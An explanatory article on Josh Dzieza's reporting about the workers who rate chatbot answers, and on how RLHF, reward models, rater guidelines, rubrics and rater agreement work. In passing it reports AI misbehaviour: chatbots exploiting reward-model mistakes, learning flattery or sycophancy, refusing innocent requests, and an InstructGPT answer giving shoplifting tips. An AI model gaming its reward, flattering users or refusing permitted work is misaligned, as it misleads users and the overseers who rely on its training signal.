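# Josh Dzieza's reporting on the people whose ratings train chatbots

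## Dzieza's 2023 article and how chatbots are trained on human ratings

*AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), by Josh Dzieza, is a magazine feature about annotators, the people companies pay to label, write or judge AI training data. Part of it covers annotators called raters, who judge a chatbot's answers, usually by choosing the better of two. AI companies use those choices in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method played a large part in turning language models, which only continue a piece of text, into chatbots that answer questions, stay polite and refuse some requests.

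The Verge, a technology news site that Dzieza joined in 2014, published the article on June 20, 2023. It was a joint project with New York magazine, which printed it as *AI Is a Lot of Work* in the issue of June 19 to July 2 and ran it online as *Inside the A.I. Factory*.

### What the article rests on

Dzieza spent six months reporting and interviewed more than two dozen annotators around the world. Many of them trained chatbots, but just as many did other work, such as sorting TikTok videos by emotion or checking shopping recommendations, so the chatbot material draws on only some of the interviews.

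He also tried annotation himself. He signed up with Remotasks, a website that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, uses to hand out tasks, and labeled clothing in social-media photos, following a manual of 43 printed pages. In a radio interview, Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023), he said he had "failed at it pretty completely." Remotasks later banned his account, presumably, he writes, because he had disguised his location to see what workers in other countries were seeing. In the article he also mentions struggling with a second task, labeling people who direct traffic, but he does not describe doing any chatbot work. On Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans*, he mentioned labeling traffic cones and "chatting with some chatbots," but he did not describe rating their answers. His reporting on rating relies on other people's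 accounts.

Dzieza's fullest account comes from a woman in Texas whom he calls Anna. Through Remotasks she joined a project code-named Dolphin, with 1,500 people in its chat room, and rated the answers of a chatbot that turned out to be Sparrow, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. A man he calls Lewis was doing small jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for such work, when a message invited him to apply to a site called Taskup.ai. Eight other workers, most of them in the United States, told similar stories about Taskup.ai, DataAnnotation.tech or Gethybrid.io. All three sites appear to belong to Surge AI, which sells feedback data to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny the connection, though he talked freely about where he thought annotation was going.

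Geoffrey Irving, a research scientist at the chatbot developer DeepMind, told Dzieza how the company's researchers check ratings and discuss hard cases. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic did not comment on how many annotators they used, what they paid them or where the annotators lived.

Dzieza's reporting is good evidence of what rating is like for the people who do it, but rather thin evidence of how common their experiences are. Chen put Surge's workforce at 100,000, and when Dzieza gives the wages of the workers he met, he warns that they are a small sample. No one confirmed that any rater in the article had worked on ChatGPT. The closest case is Victor, a Kenyan annotator whose instructions for one task almost matched those OpenAI used. Dzieza infers that Victor had probably been training ChatGPT, which is a reasonable guess.

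Dzieza's reporting is also limited by what raters can see, and more interviews would not have changed that. Raters see two answers and a button, but not what the company does with their choice. Lewis told Dzieza that this was the one thing he would change about the job. The developers' own papers are the better source for what happens after a rater clicks.

### The procedure, step by step

RLHF begins with a model that has already learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage known as pretraining. Such a model has absorbed a lot of information but hasn't been trained to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps revising, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pretrained model named George W. Bush, then continued with text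 about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, which had gone through RLHF and other further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard historical description of the procedure. The researchers turned the language model GPT-3 into a set of models they called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, the company behind Remotasks.

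The contractors wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for the model to imitate. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts, to make it more likely to produce similar text. The resulting model answered questions, though unevenly.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A comparison is a record of which of two or more answers a rater thought better. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Anna's choice between two Sparrow answers yields one.

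The last step requires scores for more answers than people can rate, so the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They took a model that had already learned from the demonstrations and removed its final layer so that it would output a single number for a prompt and an answer, instead of the next word. That number is the reward, and a higher reward means that the raters would be more likely to prefer the answer.

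**Reinforcement learning.** The chatbot writes answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step uses no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the chatbot moves toward wording that the demonstration-trained model would rarely produce. Without a penalty like this, the chatbot can learn to give answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Researchers can then collect new comparisons on the improved chatbot and repeat the last two steps.

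The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described using the same methods but collecting the data differently. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. For the comparisons, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them.

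### How a choice becomes a number

The reward model has to turn "A is better than B" into a score for A and a score for B. The usual way to do it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests. As Lambert derives it, each answer has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a reward r, and then divides top and bottom by A's strength, the result is:

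P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the rewards for the two answers. The model's predictions depend only on the difference between them, so adding five points to every answer's reward would change no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it at the average score of the demonstrations.

Solving the formula for the gap gives rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is zero if raters would split evenly, ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, if 60 percent would prefer A, and ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20, if 90 percent would.

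The reward model learns these gaps by trial and correction. For each comparison, it receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, and training lowers the average penalty. For the pair that splits raters 60 to 40, a gap of 0.41 gives an average penalty of 0.67. A gap of zero gives a slightly higher penalty, 0.69. A gap of 2.20 is overconfident and gives 0.98, because the model is badly wrong whenever a rater picks B. Training on enough such choices therefore pushes the gap toward 0.41.

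The figure of 0.41 doesn't show why the raters split. The formula gives the same result whether every rater finds A slightly better and chooses a little inconsistently, or the raters form two groups with firm and opposite views, one 1.5 times as large as the other.

Reward models are also far from perfect at predicting which answer people will prefer. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the preferred answer 69.6 percent of the time for the new contractors and 72.4 percent of the time for those they had learned from. Both rates are close to the 72.6 percent rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

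### Dzieza's one-sentence version

Dzieza sums this up in one sentence about why ChatGPT seems so human, describing a chain of AIs mimicking humans and humans rating AIs. The sentence is easier to follow backward because it puts the first step of training last.

| Dzieza's words, last clause first | Step |
|---|---|
| "an AI that was trained on human writing" | Pretraining |
| humans "pretending to be a better version" of that AI | Contractors write demonstrations |
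| "an AI that was mimicking humans" | The model after training on the demonstrations |
| "humans who were rating" that AI | Raters make comparisons |
| an AI "mimicking humans" who rate | The reward model |
| ChatGPT "was trained by" that AI | Reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores |

Each clause of the sentence describes a real training step, and the steps are in the right order. But a reader could count four AIs in it when there are two: one language model at three stages of its training, and a reward model that itself began as a language model trained on demonstrations. The sentence also leaves out the penalty for drifting, which ties the finished chatbot to the demonstrations as well as to the ratings.

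The causal claim is harder to check, because Ouyang and colleagues measured which answers people preferred, not which ones seemed human. Much of the human sound must come from pretraining on human writing. Lambert seems roughly right that demonstrations teach the model to answer in the question-and-answer format, while RLHF supplies much of the warmth and style.

### Where RLHF sits now

In 2023, RLHF was nearly the entire process that turned a language model into a chatbot. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls it "just one piece of post-training," the name for everything developers do to a model after pretraining. He also describes two other methods. Instruction tuning grew out of the demonstration step and now relies mainly on text written by other models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program, rather than a human rater, checks whether a mathematical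 answer is right or a piece of code runs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, likewise describe pipelines with many stages and no single dominant method.

To train Tülu 3, for example, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs, and some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, according to the full recipe it published in 2024. The reasoning models that followed relied far more on training with checkable answers. But DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model built to work through problems at length, still finished with a round of training that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

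Comparisons no longer have to come from people or pass through a reward model. Developers can have another AI judge the answers, or use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate scoring model. They can also grade answers against a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends rubrics for tasks that no program can check, such as judging safety or the quality of an explanation, and verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, where they are cheaper and less subjective. Human raters, too, are left with roughly the tasks that programs can't check.

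Anthropic says it still uses such workers. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical document released with the model in July 2026, the company says it engages them through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." It promises them fair pay and safe conditions but does not give their number, rates or countries. It had no comment for Dzieza on those three points either.

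## What raters are told to do, and why the instructions are unclear and keep changing

Dzieza's 2023 article describes confusing instructions in two different jobs. People labeling clothes in photographs had far too many rules, while some people rating chatbots had hardly any. His evidence that instructions constantly change comes from image labeling, so whether the same is true of chatbot rating needs to be checked separately.

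### How a clothing manual grew to 43 pages

The task Dzieza tried on Remotasks seemed to have a single rule, which was to label real items that real people can wear. He immediately made a mistake on the test when it showed him a magazine with photographs of women in dresses, because he reasoned that nobody can wear a photograph. A shirt reflected in a mirror also counted as a shirt. By the time he reached the paid work, he had to label shoes but not flippers, leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armor. He also had to leave towels unlabeled, even when someone was wearing one.

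Milagros Miceli, who studies data work at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, told Dzieza that instructions are in disarray across the industry. This is partly because of how image-recognition systems learn. A person can learn what a shirt is from a few examples, but a model needs thousands, and the people labeling them have to apply the same definition every time. When an engineer finds that some annotators have labeled reflections and others haven't, the vendor gets a new rule to pass on. A former Scale employee said the rules start out fairly simple, but after a thousand images come back, several engineers "start to argue with each other."

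So the manual grew one exception at a time. This makes some sense, because the engineers want one right answer for every image, even if that answer is odd. An annotator who guesses wrong could be banned from the task.

Chatbot raters often have no such answer to guess at. Dzieza writes that their criteria can be "honesty, or helpfulness, or just personal preference." Anna, the woman in Texas who rated DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, had to consider accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and check that the chatbot wasn't giving medical or financial advice or presenting itself as human. Another worker, on one of the sites that appear to belong to Surge AI, could rate answers by whatever criteria she wanted. She often asked about things that had come up with her seven-year-old daughter, such as which dinosaur was the largest. She told Dzieza that she hadn't quite worked out what the company was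 trying to do.

The company may have given her this freedom deliberately. If it wanted to know what ordinary users like, telling her what to like would have spoiled the data. But nobody had told her the purpose of the task, so she couldn't know whether it was deliberately open or badly written.

Dzieza doesn't describe any chatbot rater whose criteria changed partway through a project. The developers' own papers are a better source on such changes. They also show how much rating guidelines, the general instructions on what counts as a better answer, differ between companies.

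### Rules at DeepMind, intuition at Anthropic

DeepMind went furthest toward writing everything down. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) introduced the chatbot Sparrow and 23 rules for it, each short enough for a rater to understand on its own. One rule is "Do not make statements which are threatening." Others forbid Sparrow to claim feelings, pretend to have a body or say that it has done something in the real world. Some include exceptions. For example, Sparrow must not give financial advice, but it may answer general questions about investment. The researchers based the harm rules mostly on published work about harmful language and consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice. Most of the helpfulness rules came from mistakes that an early version of Sparrow kept making.

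Raters didn't have to remember all 23 rules at once. In one task, they picked the best of several replies. In another, the researchers gave them a single rule, asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it, and then asked whether Sparrow had. Before starting, raters worked through five to ten practice cases written by the researchers, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation.

Glaese and colleagues compared this approach with a single catch-all rule against harmful statements. Raters given specific rules agreed with one another more often and were better at finding particular faults. People probing for harm in general seemed less likely to think of asking for financial advice, even though their instructions listed the rule about it.

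The specific judgments also made better training data. The researchers trained one model to judge each rule separately, and another on the same ratings merged into a single safe-or-unsafe label. The rule-by-rule model scored 0.85 at spotting conversations in which Sparrow had broken a rule, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The merged-label model scored 0.77. With half the data, the rule-by-rule model still scored 0.81.

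Any such list leaves things out. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where they probed for harm in general, raters found harms that none of the specific rules covered. Glaese and colleagues concede that some requirements of good behavior are "ambiguous or under-specified," and that the rules would need substantial expansion before real use. A list like this would grow for much the same reason as the clothing manual did.

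Anna's work doesn't quite match the paper. The paper's raters were all in the United Kingdom, so she wasn't one of them. Her criteria resemble the paper's rules, but she says she weighed them together in a single choice. DeepMind may have changed its procedure or been running several at once. Changes to the guidelines could have started in the researchers' meetings about hard cases, which Geoffrey Irving said they held every week.

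Anthropic did nearly the opposite, mostly letting raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), though the researchers did specify that "lying isn't helpful." Raters asking the chatbot for help chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, while those trying to provoke bad behavior chose the more harmful one.

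The researchers gave raters so little instruction because they expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked ratings. When the researchers decided which workers to keep, about 20 people had produced some 80 percent of the data. The researchers judged these workers on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not on how they rated. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63 percent of the time. They often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, and a rule about clicking on links would probably have helped them catch these.

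OpenAI's approach was somewhere in between. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues defined helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples (a chatbot shouldn't assume that "football" means the American game), and told raters how to handle conflicts between the three. Raters were usually supposed to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They were to prefer the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't a high-stakes one such as therapy or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The guidelines ended by advising them to "use your best judgment."

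The three companies also differed in who decided how much harm a helpful answer may risk. OpenAI described the trade-off in words and had raters make it. DeepMind's researchers made most of the decision themselves. During training, they added Sparrow's preference score to the average of its scores on the rules, so each rule counted for less as the list got longer. Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, and the balance depended partly on the proportions in which the researchers mixed them.

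DeepMind's method looks clearly better on this evidence for harms that people can name in advance. The case for it is weaker for helpfulness, where even DeepMind largely let raters choose freely between replies.

### Whether chatbot guidelines keep changing

Ouyang and colleagues write that OpenAI's instructions "evolved over the course of the project" as the researchers gave feedback and got a better idea of what they wanted to measure. They also amended instructions that were confusing or inconsistent. This resembles the clothing manual, but some of the changes were more fundamental than adding exceptions.

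Early on, raters marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful," but the researchers dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the answer. Abusive text does harm when it comes from a customer-service chatbot, but it could help someone training a filter to detect abuse. The researchers switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

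Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asks how to shoplift, an answer full of practical tips should beat a refusal under the training guidelines and lose to it under the evaluation guidelines. The reward model learned only from the training comparisons. Bai and colleagues reprint an InstructGPT answer to almost exactly this question, and it does offer tips, though they warn that OpenAI had probably picked some of its published samples to show the model behaving badly. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training because a model trained to refuse might also start refusing innocent requests, a problem they left for later work.

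The contractors don't seem to have found any of this confusing. All 19 who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what to do, 11 of them strongly. But only about half of the contractors answered. The researchers had also chosen contractors partly because their rankings already matched the researchers' own, so the instructions were probably easier to follow for people who would have made most of the same choices without them. The contractors could also ask questions in a shared chat room.

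Workers on later projects describe much worse problems. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge, Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, many of them for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to do this work for AI developers. Lawyers, designers, writers and scientists all complained of contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers. Nearly everyone he interviewed said that the demands grew and the time allowed shrank as a project went on.

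People across the industry told Dzieza why the work changes so often. A developer might discover that its model is weak at chemistry and order data from a vendor, which finds chemists to produce it. After a batch is finished, work stops while the developer sees how the data affects the model, and the developer may then ask for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's cost estimate is wrong, so it cuts pay or hurries the workers. Dzieza adds that developers sometimes aren't sure what data they need.

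The clothing manual changed because photographs kept turning up that the rules didn't cover, and in principle the engineers could have covered every exception. Mercor's instructions change because the model changes, so there may never be a final version. But many of the people in this article were writing prompts and grading criteria, not choosing between two answers, so their accounts are better evidence about that newer work than about the comparisons Anna made.

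*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report the Communications Workers of America union produced with the group TechEquity, describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Of those workers, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those who had a target time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey covered data workers in general, and the union was arguing for better treatment, so the 87 percent is at best a rough guide to chatbot rating.

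More recent guidelines from OpenAI have leaked. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. They read the prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. Ouyang and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that raters can misread what the user meant because they didn't write the prompts. The summary may help with this.

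According to one of the guides Cox saw, an excellent answer is helpful and accurate, and its style is "clear, natural and appropriately warm." Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, or less likely to tell people what they want to hear. The guidelines that OpenAI excerpted in 2022 mention neither warmth nor sycophancy by name. The two aims are also in tension, and the word "appropriately" doesn't help a rater much in deciding where warmth becomes flattery.

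### Rubrics, and who decides what goes in them

Prompt-by-prompt rubrics are partly an attempt to remove this vagueness. In *Feeding the machine* (2025), also in The Verge, Dzieza and Hayden Field call data about which answers people prefer "a crude signal." A model can learn to tell users they've made an excellent point much more easily than it can learn to check facts against reliable sources. Even when experts did the rating, the answers often only sounded more expert. A program can't check a legal brief the way it can check code, so AI companies began paying lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write out what a good answer must contain.

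People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that they may spend ten hours or more on one, which might have over a dozen criteria. Some workers write rubrics, others grade them, and still others use them to grade answers. Developers keep their training rubrics private, so the article's example comes from HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published. For a question about an unresponsive neighbor, an answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole test has nearly 50,000 criteria. According to people in the industry, developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run.

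A much shorter rubric, invented for illustration, shows what changes. Suppose a user asks what to do about a landlord who hasn't returned their deposit six weeks after they moved out.

| Criterion (invented example) | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks where the tenant lives, or explains that the deadline depends on it | +4 |
| Suggests a dated letter asking for the money | +3 |
| Mentions small-claims court | +2 |
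| Gives one deadline as if it applied everywhere | −4 |
| Promises that the tenant will win | −3 |

One friendly, confident answer gives the landlord's deadline as 30 days, promises that the tenant will win, and recommends a letter and then small-claims court. It scores 3 + 2 − 4 − 3, or −2. A plainer answer that asks where the tenant lives and suggests a letter scores 7. Someone choosing on overall impression might well prefer the confident answer. A grader with the rubric only has to check five things, not decide how much weight to give a reassuring tone.

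The person who wrote the rubric has already decided that, along with much else. Of two more answers, one only asks where the tenant lives and earns 4 points. The other recommends a letter and small-claims court without mentioning location or deadlines, and wins with 5. If the question about location had been worth 6 points, the first answer would have won, and nothing in the tenant's situation determines how many points it should be worth. The rubric's writer also chose what to leave out, so an answer that reminds the tenant to check the lease for permitted deductions earns nothing extra. The grader still has to make some judgments, such as whether "usually about 30 days" counts as giving one deadline for everywhere.

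Under OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, raters had to judge whether an answer was helpful enough to make up for being slightly less truthful. A rubric's author settles such questions in advance by assigning points, one prompt at a time. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning "wants one reward function" and copes badly with several conflicting values. Her objection also applies to rubrics, because adding up the points produces the single number that training needs but doesn't show that the author weighed the conflicting values correctly.

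The annotators who write rubrics also get unclear instructions. Chris, who had lost his work drafting episodes of an unscripted television show, told Dzieza that when people asked for guidance in Mercor's chat rooms, a manager would reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." Chris complained that anyone who did so and got it wrong would be fired. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines ended with almost the same advice, but they first gave contractors pages of definitions and examples. Those contractors could also mark two answers as tied and ask the researchers questions.

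In 2023, AI executives already disagreed about whether developers would keep needing so many people. Dzieza reported in his article that year that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, expected AI companies to soon spend as many billions of dollars on human data as on computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that the need for data would fall as AI improved. Both had a financial interest in the question, since Wang's company sold the data and Altman's bought it.

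By December 2025, investors and industry insiders estimated that the companies were spending more than $10 billion a year on training data and that the amount was growing. Edwin Chen of Surge AI said the companies were still buying the older kinds of data alongside rubrics. So Wang was right about the direction, at least up to then, though the estimate doesn't show that spending on data had caught up with spending on computing. Altman's own company still had hundreds of contractors rating answers in September 2026.

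Altman's prediction fits some individual skills better than the total. Dzieza spoke to a man with a master's degree in linguistics who had written three or four rubrics a week for a year. His project needed questions that the model couldn't already answer, and late in 2025 he began to run out of them. The model found the right papers whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. Soon he was lucky to finish one rubric a week, and then the project ended. He had been out of work for five months, and the openings he saw were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

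## How raters decide which answer is more helpful or less harmful

Anna, a rater, talks to the chatbot Sparrow all day about subjects such as science-fiction novels, mathematical paradoxes, children's riddles and television shows. She keeps a notebook of topics for when she runs out. Sparrow gives two answers to each message, and Anna picks the better one based on accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, then writes out why. When both are bad, the project encourages her to write a better answer herself, which she told Dzieza she does about half the time.

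### What one choice leaves out

Suppose Anna asks who wrote a certain novel. One answer is curt but correct, and the other is friendly but names the wrong author. Anna picks the curt one because it's correct. Another rater might pick it because he likes short answers, and both choices would give a reward model the same data. Anna's written explanation would show her reason, but the preference model that Glaese and colleagues describe learned from choices and a few simple judgments, such as whether a web page displayed beside an answer supported it.

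Choosing between two answers also doesn't show how much better the chosen one was. Bai and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences. In training, they gave the rest equal weight, whether the preference was clear or modest.

Anna has to choose an answer even when both are "absolutely, ridiculously wrong." A reward model learns only the differences between scores, so her choice can't show that the winner was also terrible. Glaese and colleagues therefore asked raters to say when all the answers were poor, and trained the reward model to score those answers below zero. Anna's rewritten answers could also help by giving Sparrow good examples to imitate, but Dzieza doesn't say what DeepMind did with them.

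Mixing several criteria can produce preferences that no set of scores can represent. For example, three raters might rank three answers, one the most accurate, one the kindest and one the safest, as follows.

| Invented rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Accurate | Kind | Safe |
| Rater 2 | Kind | Safe | Accurate |
| Rater 3 | Safe | Accurate | Kind |

Two of the three raters prefer the accurate answer to the kind one, two prefer the kind one to the safe one, and two prefer the safe one to the accurate one. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best it can do is score all three answers the same. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters divide two to one.

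### Helpful bombs and harmless refusals

Dzieza asks whether a bot that helpfully explains how to make a bomb is "better" than one so harmless that it refuses to answer anything. Raters never face quite this choice, because they compare two answers to the same message rather than two bots. A refusal loses when the message is about the largest dinosaur, but it should win when the message asks for bomb-making instructions, unless the guidelines put helpfulness first, as OpenAI's did for its 2022 training data. The hard messages fall in between, such as one from a novelist who wants a character to build a bomb convincingly.

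Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict. They trained some reward models mostly on comparisons about helpfulness and others mostly on comparisons about harm, then tested each kind on the other's data. Both did much worse than the 50% expected by chance, because answers that win in one set of data tend to lose in the other. A model trained on helpfulness gives a high score to an answer that goes along with the request, but in the harm data that answer is often the dangerous one.

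Reward models trained on both kinds of comparison learned to favor help in ordinary conversations and polite refusals in harmful ones. Larger models also depended less on the exact mixture. A single score can therefore represent both preferences, provided that raters have supplied enough examples of each. Bai and colleagues regretted having raters who were trying to provoke harm pick the worse of two replies. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, so the exchange kept getting worse. This was useful for exploring bad behavior but probably not for teaching good behavior, and they recommend having raters pick the better reply instead.

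DeepMind found the same conflict in its raters' choices. When the researchers trained Sparrow only to produce answers that raters preferred, raters liked it much more, but it also broke more rules. This may be partly because many of the people choosing between answers had never worked on the tasks about rules, so they could pick a rule-breaking answer without knowing it. When the researchers added the rule judgments and hostile conversations to the training, Sparrow broke the rules less often, and raters still clearly preferred it to the chatbot DeepMind had started with.

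### Four researchers and a boyfriend

Dzieza also mentions that Sparrow's makers took a turn at annotating, and four of them ended up debating whether the chatbot had assumed a user's gender. Glaese and colleagues' paper includes an edited extract from the discussion, which took place on Slack, and it differs a little from what Dzieza's summary suggests.

A user trying to trick Sparrow asked for help finding a boyfriend, ideally someone kind and caring, "like you." Sparrow answered that it couldn't feel love. It added that they had already established that the user was looking for a man, and "I'm clearly not a male."

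One researcher asked whether this was good. A second said Sparrow had assumed that the user was female. A third replied that it had only assumed the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said, and the second immediately agreed. A fourth then objected that "clearly not a male" leaves open that Sparrow has some other gender. Glaese and colleagues conclude that Sparrow hadn't broken the first rule but might have broken a different one, presumably the rule against pretending to have a human identity, which lists gender as an example. They add that Sparrow had no need to mention gender at all.

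The debate about the user's gender ended after one reply because it came from a misreading. Working alone, the second researcher would have recorded a violation that hadn't happened. The fourth researcher's objection is harder to classify, because people could read Sparrow's sentence correctly and still disagree about whether it implies a gender, or whether that matters.

Irving told Dzieza that DeepMind's researchers also rerate data themselves at weekly meetings, and consult experts in ethics or the subject when a case is especially tricky. These meetings should be good for catching misreadings and finding unclear rules, but they can't cover much of the data. Raters produced 14,576 conversations just by trying to make Sparrow break its rules. When the researchers overrule a rater on a question of values, they replace the rater's values with their own, and talking to an ethicist only partly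 solves that. Glaese and colleagues think subtle cases need this sort of back-and-forth, and suggest that capable chatbots could eventually supply some of the corrections.

### How often raters agree

Dzieza writes that OpenAI researchers working on summaries agreed only 60 percent of the time that a summary was good. His figure comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), but the paper measured how often two researchers picked the same text as the best of four. They did so about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random picks. If they had instead given yes-or-no answers about whether a summary was good, random answers would have matched half the time, so 60 percent would have been a much worse result.

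To compare tasks with different numbers of options, one can subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

(0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47

On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The table applies the same correction to the other figures, assuming that a guesser is equally likely to pick any option.

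| Who agreed with whom | Choice | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with one another, Ziegler and colleagues | Best of 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Paid raters with one another, on summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | Best of 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Paid raters with one another, on positive-sounding text, Ziegler and colleagues | Best of 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Sparrow's raters with one another, Glaese and colleagues | Best of 3 | 67% | 0.51 |
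| InstructGPT's contractors with one another, Ouyang and colleagues | Better of 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic's researchers with its raters, Bai and colleagues | Better of 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

After the correction, the 60 percent that Dzieza presents as a sign of trouble is about as good as InstructGPT's 73 percent. The paid raters in the 2019 study would have made his point better. Their choices trained the model, and they agreed with one another far less than the researchers did. (The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 percent as the researchers' agreement with the paid raters, but its appendix, which has the fuller breakdown, gives them as the raters' agreement with one another.)

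Ouyang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their agreement rates. Their contractors ranked several answers at once, so the table presents the rates as agreement on pairs of answers, which is an assumption. A separate group of contractors, whom OpenAI hadn't screened, agreed with one another more often than the screened group did, 77.3 percent of the time. So the screening, which favored people who rated as the researchers did, doesn't seem to have made the contractors more consistent with one another. The 63 percent comes from only about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspect were an unrepresentative sample.

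Agreement also depends on how similar the answers are. Ziegler and colleagues point out that raters often had to choose between similar texts from the same model, where there may be no right answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed 70.8 percent of the time on summaries from a model trained on human-written examples, but only 60.4 percent on summaries from a model further trained on raters' preferences. The second figure has a margin of error of about six points. Still, one would expect agreement to fall if training removes the obviously bad summaries and leaves raters to choose among decent ones.

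Raters still disagree when they are selected more carefully. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, the researchers hired 16 native English speakers with degrees who had each judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Their agreement ranged from about 60 to 74 percent, depending on the task.

Narrower questions do more to help raters agree. Glaese and colleagues compared a catch-all rule with specific ones, measuring agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.37 on whether Sparrow had broken the general rule and 0.53 on whether it had broken any specific one. It was still low for subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

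### Mistakes, values, or no opinion at all

Like the gap between two rewards, an agreement rate can't show why people disagree. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each rater independently finds it 84 percent of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84 percent of raters have one set of values, 16 percent another, and the two groups disagree about every comparison. The agreement rate is again 73 percent.

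What a developer should do depends on whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different values. If they make mistakes, hiring three people for each comparison and taking the majority raises accuracy from 84 to 93 percent. If they have different values, taking the majority makes it more likely that the minority's view is left out. OpenAI couldn't have used most of its InstructGPT data to find out which was happening, because most comparisons were each rated by only one contractor. Ouyang and colleagues say this was to save money.

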